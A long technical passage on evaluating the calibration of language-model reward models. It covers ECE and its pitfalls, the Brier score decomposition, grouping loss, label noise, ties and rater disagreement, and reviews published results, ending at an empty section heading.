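A reward model that gives every pair a win probability of 0.5 can be calibrated but can't choose between responses. On a symmetrised set, exactly half the labels are 1, so this model's ECE has no noise floor and is exactly 0 for any number of pairs.

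The model from the third section, with a confidence of 0.75 on every pair and an accuracy of 75%, also has an ECE of 0. It is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so a developer who wanted human raters to check its least certain choices would have to pick them at random. When a prompt has three responses, a real reward model can't have a confidence of 0.75 on all three pairs, because the largest of the three margins is the sum of the other two.

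ECE can also fall when the training data get worse. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, before training reward models on it. The models kept 93–95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, and their win probabilities moved towards 0.5. In the paper's example, ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration may really have improved, because the reward margins learned from the original labels were probably too large. But a developer who looked only at ECE would choose the model trained on corrupted labels.

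Accuracy reveals the flaw in the model that always gives 0.5, but not in the one whose confidence is always 0.75. A proper scoring rule reveals both flaws, so readers need accuracy and a proper score to interpret an ECE.

### The Brier score

Log loss is one proper score, and the Brier score is another. For predicted probabilities p and labels y,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives them step by step. Take all entries with the same predicted probability p_k. Let w_k be their share of the test set and q_k the fraction of them with a label of 1. Their average squared difference is

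q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the labels, which remains even if p_k equals q_k. Averaging over all values of k and splitting the variance into two parts gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the fraction of all labels that are 1. The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

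- Reliability is the average squared gap, so despite its name, lower is better. Its square root is at least as large as the ECE.
- Resolution is higher when different predictions go with different observed frequencies.
- Uncertainty depends only on the labels.

If a bin contains different probabilities, the formula is only approximate.

On a symmetrised set, ȳ is exactly 1/2, so uncertainty is always 1/4. That is also the Brier score of a model that always gives 0.5. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its score is below its uncertainty, which here means below 0.25. A reward model can fail this test even if it ranks pairs better than chance. For example, a model with 0.95 confidence on every pair and 60% accuracy would score 0.36.

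The confidence method gives the same Brier score and, with mirrored bins, the same reliability. But its outcome is whether each choice is correct, so uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, as in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019). Resolution is therefore lower than on the symmetrised set by (a − 1/2)². The remaining resolution measures only how well confidence separates the model's correct choices from its mistakes. For the model that always has a confidence of 0.75, resolution is 0.0625 on the symmetrised set and 0 under the confidence method.

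The next table compares this model with reward models A and B from the first section. A is calibrated, with a confidence of 0.60 on half the pairs and 0.90 on the other half. B's margins are twice A's. Resolution is calculated on the symmetrised set.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
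| Confidence always 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| A | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.572 |

A and the model with constant confidence have the same accuracy and the same ECE, but A has a lower Brier score because it distinguishes close pairs from lopsided ones. B also has a lower Brier score than the constant model, despite its higher ECE. Choosing by ECE would rule out B, even though halving B's margins would turn it into A.

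B scores slightly worse than the constant model on log loss, because log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the same kind of decomposition to strictly proper scores in general, including log loss. On a symmetrised set, the uncertainty term for log loss is log 2, or 0.693.

A proper score, such as the Brier score, is also hard to interpret by itself, because it includes disagreement among raters that no model could predict. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a Brier score of 0.15 could be the best possible result on one dataset and a poor one on another. Brier scores are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same pairs.

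### Errors that cancel between categories

Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.8 on every pair in a benchmark with two categories of equal size. It is correct on 90% of the pairs in one category and 70% in the other. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. Within each category, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10, so each category's ECE is 0.10.

If all categories use the same bins, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the category ECEs weighted by size. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of confidence minus outcome for two categories in one bin, and let n be the total number of pairs. The bin adds |S₁ + S₂|/n to the pooled ECE and (|S₁| + |S₂|)/n to the weighted average, and the second amount is never smaller than the first. The pooled ECE can be higher than an unweighted average. If one category has 900 pairs and an ECE of 0.10, and the other has 100 pairs and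 an ECE of 0, the pooled ECE is 0.09 but the unweighted average is 0.05.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the pooled ECE of Laya, a model that picks from a list of options. On 1,065 synthetic questions, the pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average over four groups of questions was 0.143. The model was overconfident by 0.22 on 270 questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on 681 questions with three to five.

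Part of that increase comes from the equal weights, which give a group of 25 questions as much influence as the group of 681. A perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.20 on those 25 questions by chance. But the average is still well above 0.073 when the groups are weighted by size, because the differences between mean confidence and accuracy in the three larger groups alone bring it to at least 0.098.

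*RewardUQ* computes the ECE within each of RewardBench's four categories, using weights for the subcategories, and then averages the four results equally. RewardBench has 358 chat pairs and 1,431 reasoning pairs, so an average chat pair counts about four times as much as an average reasoning pair. The result can't be compared directly with an ECE computed from all 2,985 pairs at once.

Averaging over categories also raises the noise floor, because each category has fewer pairs and noise in one can't cancel noise in another. If the K categories are equally large and each occupies as many bins as the pooled set, the floor rises by a factor of √K. For RewardBench, the four category floors calculated earlier average 0.029, compared with 0.013 for the pooled set.

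*RewardUQ* doesn't specify whether the subcategory weights apply to individual pairs or to separate ECEs for the subcategories. Separate ECEs would raise the floor to roughly 0.065, a large part of any measured value below 0.1. The simulation test from the previous section gives the right floor in either case if it repeats the same averaging in every round.

A low overall ECE is also weaker evidence of accuracy in some categories than in others. Thies and colleagues ranked the reward models on RewardBench 2 by ECE and by their accuracy in each category. The two rankings agreed most for safety and staying on topic, and least for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong, so confidence is a weaker sign of correctness there.

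### Is the probability right for each pair?

Listing the ECE for every category still doesn't show whether the probability for a particular pair is right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 60% probability of cancer. Half of those patients could belong to a group in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to a group in which only 20% do.

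The cost of such differences is called grouping loss. Let p be the predicted probability for a pair, c the observed frequency among all pairs with that prediction, and q the true probability for the pair itself. The expected Brier score is then

E(p − c)² + E(c − q)² + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is reliability, the second is grouping loss, and the third is the unavoidable disagreement among raters. In the example with two categories, if the true probability is 0.9 for every pair in one category and 0.7 for every pair in the other, the Brier score of 0.16 consists of 0 for reliability, 0.01 for grouping loss and 0.15 for disagreement.

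Grouping loss is hard to measure because most pairs have only one label, which isn't enough to determine q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take predictions with similar confidence, use half the data to split them into regions based on the network's internal features, and compare the regions' accuracy on the other half. They then subtract the part of the variation that comes from sampling noise and binning. If a group with a confidence of 0.7 splits into equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01, because the estimate doesn't include differences within a region.

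In one study, most of 15 image classifiers had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic had it only on topics absent from its training data. Recalibration didn't remove the grouping loss, because inputs with the same confidence before recalibration still have the same confidence afterwards. This matters for reward models because benchmarks often contain prompts unlike those used in training.

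Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection, at every level of confidence. For preference pairs, the groups must be defined by which response has the feature in question. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the margin in favour of the longer response but is otherwise well calibrated. At a confidence of 0.75, its accuracy would be about 65% when the higher-scoring response is the longer one and 83% when it is the shorter one. If both cases were equally common, overall accuracy would be 74%, and the ECE would be only about 0.01. Grouping pairs by how much the two responses differ in length would not reveal the problem either, because each group would contain both cases.

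The evidence that real reward models have such errors is mostly indirect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusted the scores of 33 reward models for response length and improved the RewardBench results of nearly all of them. Rescaling the margins alone wouldn't change accuracy, so the improvement suggests that the models' errors depended on length. *CHARM* (2025) compared how often a reward model preferred one language model's responses to another's with the win rates expected from human votes, and found that the reward model overvalued some language models' responses. Both papers use "calibration" to mean correcting the scores, and neither result is an ECE.

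*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures group errors directly, though for a prompted language model rather than a reward model. The model states how likely the first of two answers is to be preferred, and the paper's method uses the answers' content to correct these probabilities. On about 74,000 safety-related pairs, the largest error in any group defined by relative length fell from 22% to 6%. Temperature scaling, which ignores groups, reduced log loss from 0.73 to 0.63, and the new method reduced it to 0.57. Part of that gain may come from learning the raters' preferences rather than from better calibration, since accuracy also rose, from 63% to 69%. On a dataset of 709 pairs, the groups were so small that even the uncorrected error of 16% wasn't strong evidence of miscalibration.

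*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets an even stricter target of matching the share of annotators who prefer each response in every individual pair. Its method trains several reward models that each vote for one response, and uses the share of votes as the probability. Ensembles of two to four models matched annotators more closely than any single voting model could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. A single voting model is easy to beat, however, because it can only give probabilities of 0 or 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model can also give values in between, such as 0.7.

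## Which labels should the probabilities match?

ECE compares a reward model's probabilities with frequencies in the test labels, so its meaning depends on what the labels record. A label can record one rater's choice, the majority vote of several raters, or a verified fact, such as which of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct. A model can be calibrated to one kind of label and badly miscalibrated to another.

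### A frequency of what?

If 70% of all choices between two responses favour the first, a win probability of 0.7 is correct whether 70% of raters always prefer that response and 30% never do, or every rater picks it 70% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* assumes that each rater has a fixed preference, so its target is the share of raters who prefer the first response. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each rater a probability of choosing the first response and averages these probabilities over all raters, which covers both cases.

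Asking the same people twice can distinguish the two cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how language models use memory, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

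If a rater makes their usual choice with probability a each time, two of their judgments of the same pair agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 0.68 when a is 0.8, which would mean these raters departed from their usual choice about one time in five. The estimate is rough, because there were only 75 comparisons and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change.

### One label per pair is enough for ECE

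If raters prefer the first response with true frequency q, a single label is 1 with probability q. The labels in a large bin therefore average close to the mean of the true frequencies, so one label per pair is enough to estimate ECE. This requires each rater to be a random draw from the population of interest. If five contractors supply all the labels, the ECE measures calibration to those contractors' preferences.

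For a fixed number of labels, it is even better to collect only one per pair. If a bin has L labels in total and m labels on each pair, the variance of its observed frequency is

[m × Var(q) + E(q(1 − q))] / L

where Var(q) is the variance of the true frequencies in the bin and E(q(1 − q)) is the average of q(1 − q). Suppose q is 0.6 for half the pairs and 0.9 for the rest. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.014 for 1,000 pairs with one label each, and 0.016 for 250 pairs with four each.

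Checking a single pair takes many more labels. With ten raters and a true frequency of 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of 0.14, and reducing that to 0.05 would take 84 raters. Few preference datasets have even ten per pair. *Judging with Confidence* used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of 1,000 test prompts ten times, so that test set measures calibration to the AI model's judgments.

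Vote shares from a few raters are also noisy labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that scoring predictions against the votes of n raters adds q(1 − q)/n to the expected squared error, where q is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. With four raters and q = 0.7, even a perfect prediction would typically miss the observed share by about 0.23.

### Label errors look like overconfidence

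Suppose that the first response really is better in a fraction q of some group of pairs, and that a fraction e of the labels is wrong. The first response then wins in the correctly labelled pairs where it is better, (1 − e)q, and in the wrongly labelled pairs where it is worse, e(1 − q):

observed frequency = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = q − e(2q − 1)

The table shows what happens to a model that is perfectly calibrated to the correct answers if 20% of the labels are wrong.

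| Confidence | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 20% wrong labels | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

If the five levels are equally common, the model's ECE is 0.10. The earlier example of 200 pairs had an ECE of 0.09 and accuracies of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80 at the same confidences. Margins twice the right size could explain that result, but so could a perfectly calibrated model tested against raters who are wrong a fifth of the time.

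When confidence exceeds accuracy, the margins may be too large or some of the labels may be wrong. Accuracy at very large margins can help distinguish these explanations. At a margin of 6, confidence is 0.998. If the margins are twice as large as they should be, accuracy is about 0.95, but if a fifth of the labels are wrong, it is about 0.80 and can't rise further at larger margins.

A model calibrated to these raters' labels looks underconfident on a benchmark with correct labels. For pairs in which the first response is really better 95% of the time, it gives a win probability of 0.77, which is 0.18 too low for the benchmark. Only a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 can be calibrated to both sets of labels.

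The formula uses only the average error rate at each level of confidence, so the rate can vary between pairs. Raters probably err less when one response is much better. Applying the same calculation as before to the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives departures of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. With an error rate of 15%, a frequency of 0.95 would appear as 0.815 instead of 0.77.

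### What agreement rates imply

If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently at a rate e, two raters agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so we can estimate e from how often they agree.

| Labels | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | about 80% | 11% |
| Summaries | 76% | 14% |
| Responses to instructions | 73% | 16% |

The figure for instructions is the one OpenAI reported for its contractors. Shen and colleagues quote the figure for summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). The legal figure comes from *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,331 pairs with reference answers. Its developers rechecked 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so the legal figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

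Raw agreement also depends on how one-sided the comparisons are. In *ActReview* (2026), two annotators who compared AI-written peer reviews made the same choice 93% of the time. But two annotators who each chose the same system 90% of the time, independently and at random, would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports weighted kappas of only 0.27 for MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

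Average majority shares need a similar correction. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* lists 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries. If raters chose between responses at random, the average majority share would be 69% with four raters and 75% with three. Only the Reddit figure, with an average of 7.6 raters per pair, is clearly above chance. The MultiPref figure is below chance, probably because votes for a tie still count in the total. The shares listed for MultiPref are all multiples of a quarter, whereas dropping one tie from four votes would leave three votes and give shares in thirds.

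### Disagreement without error

The implied error rates depend on every pair having a right answer, but Zhang and colleagues argue that many pairs don't have one. They found that raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes of the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. Other likely causes included formatting, vague prompts and disagreement about when a model should refuse.

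Some researchers conclude that most disagreement between raters reflects individual taste rather than error. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes a similar case for labelling tasks in general, and recommends training on the full distribution of votes. If this is right, when 70% of raters prefer one response, the correct target is often 0.7 rather than 1.

The evidence on why raters disagree is suggestive at best. Two responses usually differ in length or format even when that difference isn't what divided the raters, and the authors who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). Some splits must also come from raters who would choose differently on another day.

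### Majority votes, filtered pairs and benchmarks

Many datasets combine several votes into one label or keep only pairs that raters agreed on. Both practices move label frequencies away from 0.5. The table shows how often the label favours the first response when individual raters prefer it 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and vote independently.

| Label | 60% prefer it | 75% prefer it | 90% prefer it |
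|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Majority of three | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Majority of five | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Two raters, split pairs dropped | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Three raters, split pairs dropped | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

A model calibrated to individual choices looks underconfident in every row except the first. Dropping the pairs on which two raters disagree squares the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. This has the same effect on the target as doubling every correct margin. Such filtering is easy to overlook. For example, the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues restored them for their study.

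With enough raters, a majority label always favours the more popular response, even if only 60% prefer it. A model that correctly gives 0.6 would then look underconfident by 0.4. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work on language inference that found calibration to the majority label problematic for this reason.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench contain pairs that their developers built or chose to have a clear answer. The true frequency for each pair is therefore 0 or 1, but calibration is still meaningful across pairs with the same confidence. On these benchmarks, the probability describes the model's uncertainty about the correct answer rather than the split among raters. A low ECE is therefore only weak evidence that the probabilities match the choices of ordinary raters.

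In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either vote shares or majority labels and compared their Brier scores on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives their results for a three-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Training labels | Brier score, RewardBench | Brier score, PPE-P |
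|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | majority | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | vote shares | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | majority | 0.178 | 0.285 |

When trained on MultiPref, the model using majority labels had a better Brier score than the one using vote shares on pairs with clear answers, but a worse score on human preferences. With HelpSteer3, vote shares gave better scores on both. The Brier score also rewards correct ranking, so these differences aren't due to calibration alone. On PPE-P, three of the four models scored above 0.25, which is worse than giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

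### Ties

Some raters can answer that two responses are about equally good. An evaluator can drop these answers or count them as half a win for each response, as *ActReview* does. If a fraction t of the answers are ties and the first response wins a fraction q of the rest, counting ties as half gives an observed frequency of

(1 − t)q + t/2

This is the label-error formula with e = t/2. A 40% tie rate therefore lowers a frequency of 0.95 to 0.77, as 20% wrong labels would.

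Dropping ties is consistent if the developer also dropped them from the training data, because the win probability then describes only raters who have a preference. But dropping ties removes the pairs on which a reward model should be least confident. Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability that reward models gave to the response they scored higher. They compared pairs on which no rater rejected the majority's choice with pairs that most raters called a tie.

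| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every rater's label | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every rater's label | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

If a tie counts as half a win for each response, confidence on a pair that everyone calls a tie should be 0.5. By that standard, Skywork, a public reward model, was overconfident by roughly 0.26 on the tied pairs, and a test set without ties can't show this. Thies and colleagues had to leave out RewardBench 2's Ties category because their method assumes a single best response.

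### Pairs that divide raters

A calibrated model should also be less confident when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's label. They also tested whether a small margin could identify pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Their own Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, and Skywork scored 0.49.

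Models that predict a range of rewards for each response did somewhat better, at 0.55 to 0.65. A Bradley–Terry model computes its probability from the margin alone, so it can't distinguish two nearly identical responses from two very different ones that split the raters evenly. Both pairs should get a probability of 0.5, so a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing them. However, the model also fails to give smaller margins to pairs that divide the raters, which makes its probabilities wrong. Pooled ECE can miss this error because overconfidence on divided pairs can cancel underconfidence on agreed pairs.

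*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* sets a target that doesn't allow such cancellation. Its ensemble of k voting reward models, which the previous section introduced, has weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. The total weight of the models that score the first response higher is the predicted share p̂. If p* is the share of the annotator population that prefers the first response, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

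E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. An ε of 0 requires the right share for practically every pair.

An ensemble can match some preferences that a single Bradley–Terry model can't. In the first section's example, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C 75% of the time each. Four equally weighted models can reproduce all three percentages if two rank the responses A > B > C, one ranks them A > C > B, and one ranks them B > C > A.

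The paper also proves that a small ensemble can be enough. If the k models are the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would bring the typical gap down to 0.1 or less. Nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences, so the practical method trains the models one after another. The first model fits the observed vote shares, each later model fits the remaining error, and the method recalculates all the weights after each addition.

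The researchers trained eight models on each of four datasets, one of which used the scores of ten reward models in place of human votes. Small ensembles beat any single voting model, but a single voting model is a weak baseline, as the previous section described. Even the best one has a squared error of 0.0625 on a pair that splits 75 to 25. Whether the ensembles match vote shares better than a well-trained Bradley–Terry model remains open.

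### Errors that raters share

More raters give a better estimate of what raters prefer, but they don't correct a mistake that most raters make. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a right and a wrong answer to a technical question. In 70 pairs, 90% of raters choose the right answer. In the other 30, the wrong answer is more polished and 90% choose it. A reward model that gives the raters' favourite a probability of 0.90 in every pair is perfectly calibrated to their choices. But the favourite is the right answer in only 70% of pairs, so the model is overconfident by 0.20 about which answer is right.

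Agreement rates don't reveal errors that raters share. Two raters agree on 82% of these judgments, which would imply a 10% error rate if their errors were independent, but the actual rate is 34%. Majority voting would mislabel almost all of the 30 misleading pairs.

The taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* can't detect such errors either, because it covers only pairs on which raters disagreed. The paper notes that errors can be hard to spot, and cites earlier work in which raters' judgments of correctness almost perfectly matched their judgments of overall quality. A rater who misjudges correctness is therefore likely to prefer the wrong response.

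Testing for shared errors requires labels from experts or a reliable checker, such as a program that runs the code in each response. Expert labels can also contain mistakes. If the 80% agreement in *LegalRewardBench* reflected independent errors in its final labels, a true frequency of 0.95 would appear as 0.85.

The most informative test set has labels from both the raters and the checker on the same pairs. If a model is calibrated to the raters but overconfident against the checker, the raters probably share its mistakes. If it is calibrated to the checker but looks overconfident against the raters, ordinary rater error is the more likely cause.

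## Are reward models overconfident?

Many reward models are overconfident on at least some kinds of pairs, but the published figures support a narrower claim than they seem to. Some measure something other than the ECE of win probabilities, and others give the size of the error but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Two results on the same summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, drew an early reliability diagram for a language reward model. They hoped that asking raters about only the most informative pairs would reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy. They fine-tuned a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, with 417 million parameters, on 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, labeled by the human raters of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

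The diagram groups predictions into ten bins by confidence and shows how often those in each bin match the human labels. It covers the training pairs, 33,083 validation pairs, 50,719 test pairs and 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which weren't in the training data. Gleave and Irving describe the model as well calibrated and found that calibration improved with larger models and more data. With ten occupied bins, the noise floor would be about 0.004 for the Reddit test pairs and 0.02 for the news pairs, so the Reddit set was large enough to reveal small calibration errors.

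Gleave and Irving also trained ensembles. The members of each ensemble had different randomly initialised last layers and were trained on different halves of the comparisons. Averaging the members' probabilities never raises confidence above the members' average. If two members give the first response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8, but the averaged probability is only 0.6. An ensemble can therefore be less overconfident than its members. Gleave and Irving suspect that their members were too similar to one another, so the effect was probably small here.

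Good calibration didn't reduce the number of labels needed. Training on the pairs with win probabilities closest to 0.5 worked no better than training on randomly chosen pairs. Gleave and Irving suggest that raters' choices on these pairs are often close to random, so one more label adds little information.

Few researchers followed up at first. *RewardUQ* cites only two examples of ECE applied to preference probabilities: Gleave and Irving, and a 2023 paper on ensembles by Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues. In 2024, Shen and colleagues counted only one earlier study of reward model calibration.

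LeVine and colleagues tested another model on summaries from the same collection and got a much worse result. The model is a public one from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. It ranked 72.3% of the pairs correctly and had a ten-bin ECE of 0.145. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of test pairs, but sampling noise could produce an error this large in a calibrated model only if there were only a few dozen pairs.

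Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the error either. The model's training data came from the same collection, so a well-fitted model would have learned how often raters disagree. Gleave and Irving's result also suggests that a reward model can be well calibrated on these labels. The two models differ in architecture and training, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

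### Changed prompts and responses

LeVine and colleagues then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures by adding the ECE to the accuracy. The sum is the model's mean confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
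|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

On this reading, translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points but confidence by only 1.1. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and confidence by 5.7, so calibration improved.

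The paper's table doesn't show whether these errors are overconfidence or underconfidence, but at least some of the error on translated responses must be overconfidence. If the model were never overconfident, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy minus its calibration error, or 65.7% − 20.0% = 45.7%, and confidence can't be below 50%.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with probabilities ranging from low to high, and ran ten trials. When they damaged the responses mildly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and they describe the model as overconfident in this range. Under heavy damage, confidence also fell to near the level of accuracy, so the ECE was lower than for intact summaries. Results for translated responses were similar to those at a damage probability of about 15%.

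Mild damage to the summaries made calibration worse, which suggests that the model was already overconfident on the intact ones. If it had been underconfident by 0.145, the gap would have narrowed at first, because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

The low ECE under heavy damage is less impressive than it sounds. If both summaries are nonsense, a model can have a low ECE simply because its confidence and accuracy are both close to 50%. LeVine and colleagues also question the labels for heavily damaged summaries, because raters judged the originals and might not prefer the same one after the damage.

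The same doubt applies to milder changes, but less strongly. Suppose translation didn't affect the model's choices and only reversed which summary was better in some pairs. It would have to reverse about 15% of pairs to lower accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translation errors probably don't reverse that many, so they are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Changes to the prompt affected calibration much less than changes to the responses. Even random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected, which suggests that the model scores a summary largely without using the original text. Another reason is that the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores. Because the responses share a prompt, a prompt change that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect the margin. Damage to the responses changes two different texts, so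 its effects may not cancel out.

The ECEs for translated text have standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 across the three languages. These don't include sampling noise, because all three languages use the same pairs and labels. The rise from 0.145 to 0.200 and the fall to 0.108 could both be partly noise if the test set had only a few hundred pairs.

### Models chosen for good calibration

*RewardUQ* covers many more models, built from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. It compares four methods that add an uncertainty estimate to each score, three of which average the scores of 8 to 20 variants of a model. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 pairs, and two others with about 77,000 and 273,000.

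On RewardBench, the ECE was typically below 0.1. In reliability diagrams for reward models trained from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller models' win probabilities clustered around 0.5, and these models were slightly overconfident on the pairs where they were more certain.

These models were selected partly for low calibration error, so the results don't show how an untuned reward model behaves. For each method, the researchers tried a range of settings, such as the learning rate, and discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. They applied a similar limit to the uncertainty estimates, then picked the best remaining settings. By comparison, the model that Shen and colleagues trained on the original UltraFeedback labels had an ECE of 0.183 on the same benchmark.

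A reward model's ECE can be higher on RewardBench than in validation because RewardBench uses different pairs. Some of the increase may be noise, though, since noise alone produces an average ECE of at least about 0.03 across RewardBench's four categories.

The small models may be more overconfident than their slight overconfidence on RewardBench suggests. An AI model produced the UltraFeedback labels. If some of them are wrong, a model calibrated to them should look underconfident on RewardBench, where the answers are clearer.

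*RewardUQ* also attributes "higher overconfidence" to larger models, but this refers to something other than win probabilities. Each method gives a response's score an interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The authors rank models by

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is accuracy, CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and correct, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. The next table compares two invented models.

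| Model | Accuracy | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 80% | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Larger | 82% | 50% | 8% | 0.35 |

The larger model is more accurate but ranks lower because it makes twice as many confident mistakes. The paper reports that gains in this score diminished as models grew, and it attributes this to overconfidence.

A model can be overconfident in this sense even if its win probabilities are calibrated. If two responses score 1.0 ± 0.04 and 0.9 ± 0.04, the intervals don't overlap, so the prediction counts as confident even though the win probability is only 0.52. The ranking score is therefore not evidence that larger models have a higher ECE. Gleave and Irving's finding is evidence of the opposite, although their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

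An ensemble built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did show a sharp increase in the calibration error of its interval bounds, which the authors suggest may come from overfitting. This error counts lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so it can come from overconfidence or underconfidence. It is also not an ECE of win probabilities.

### One correct response out of four

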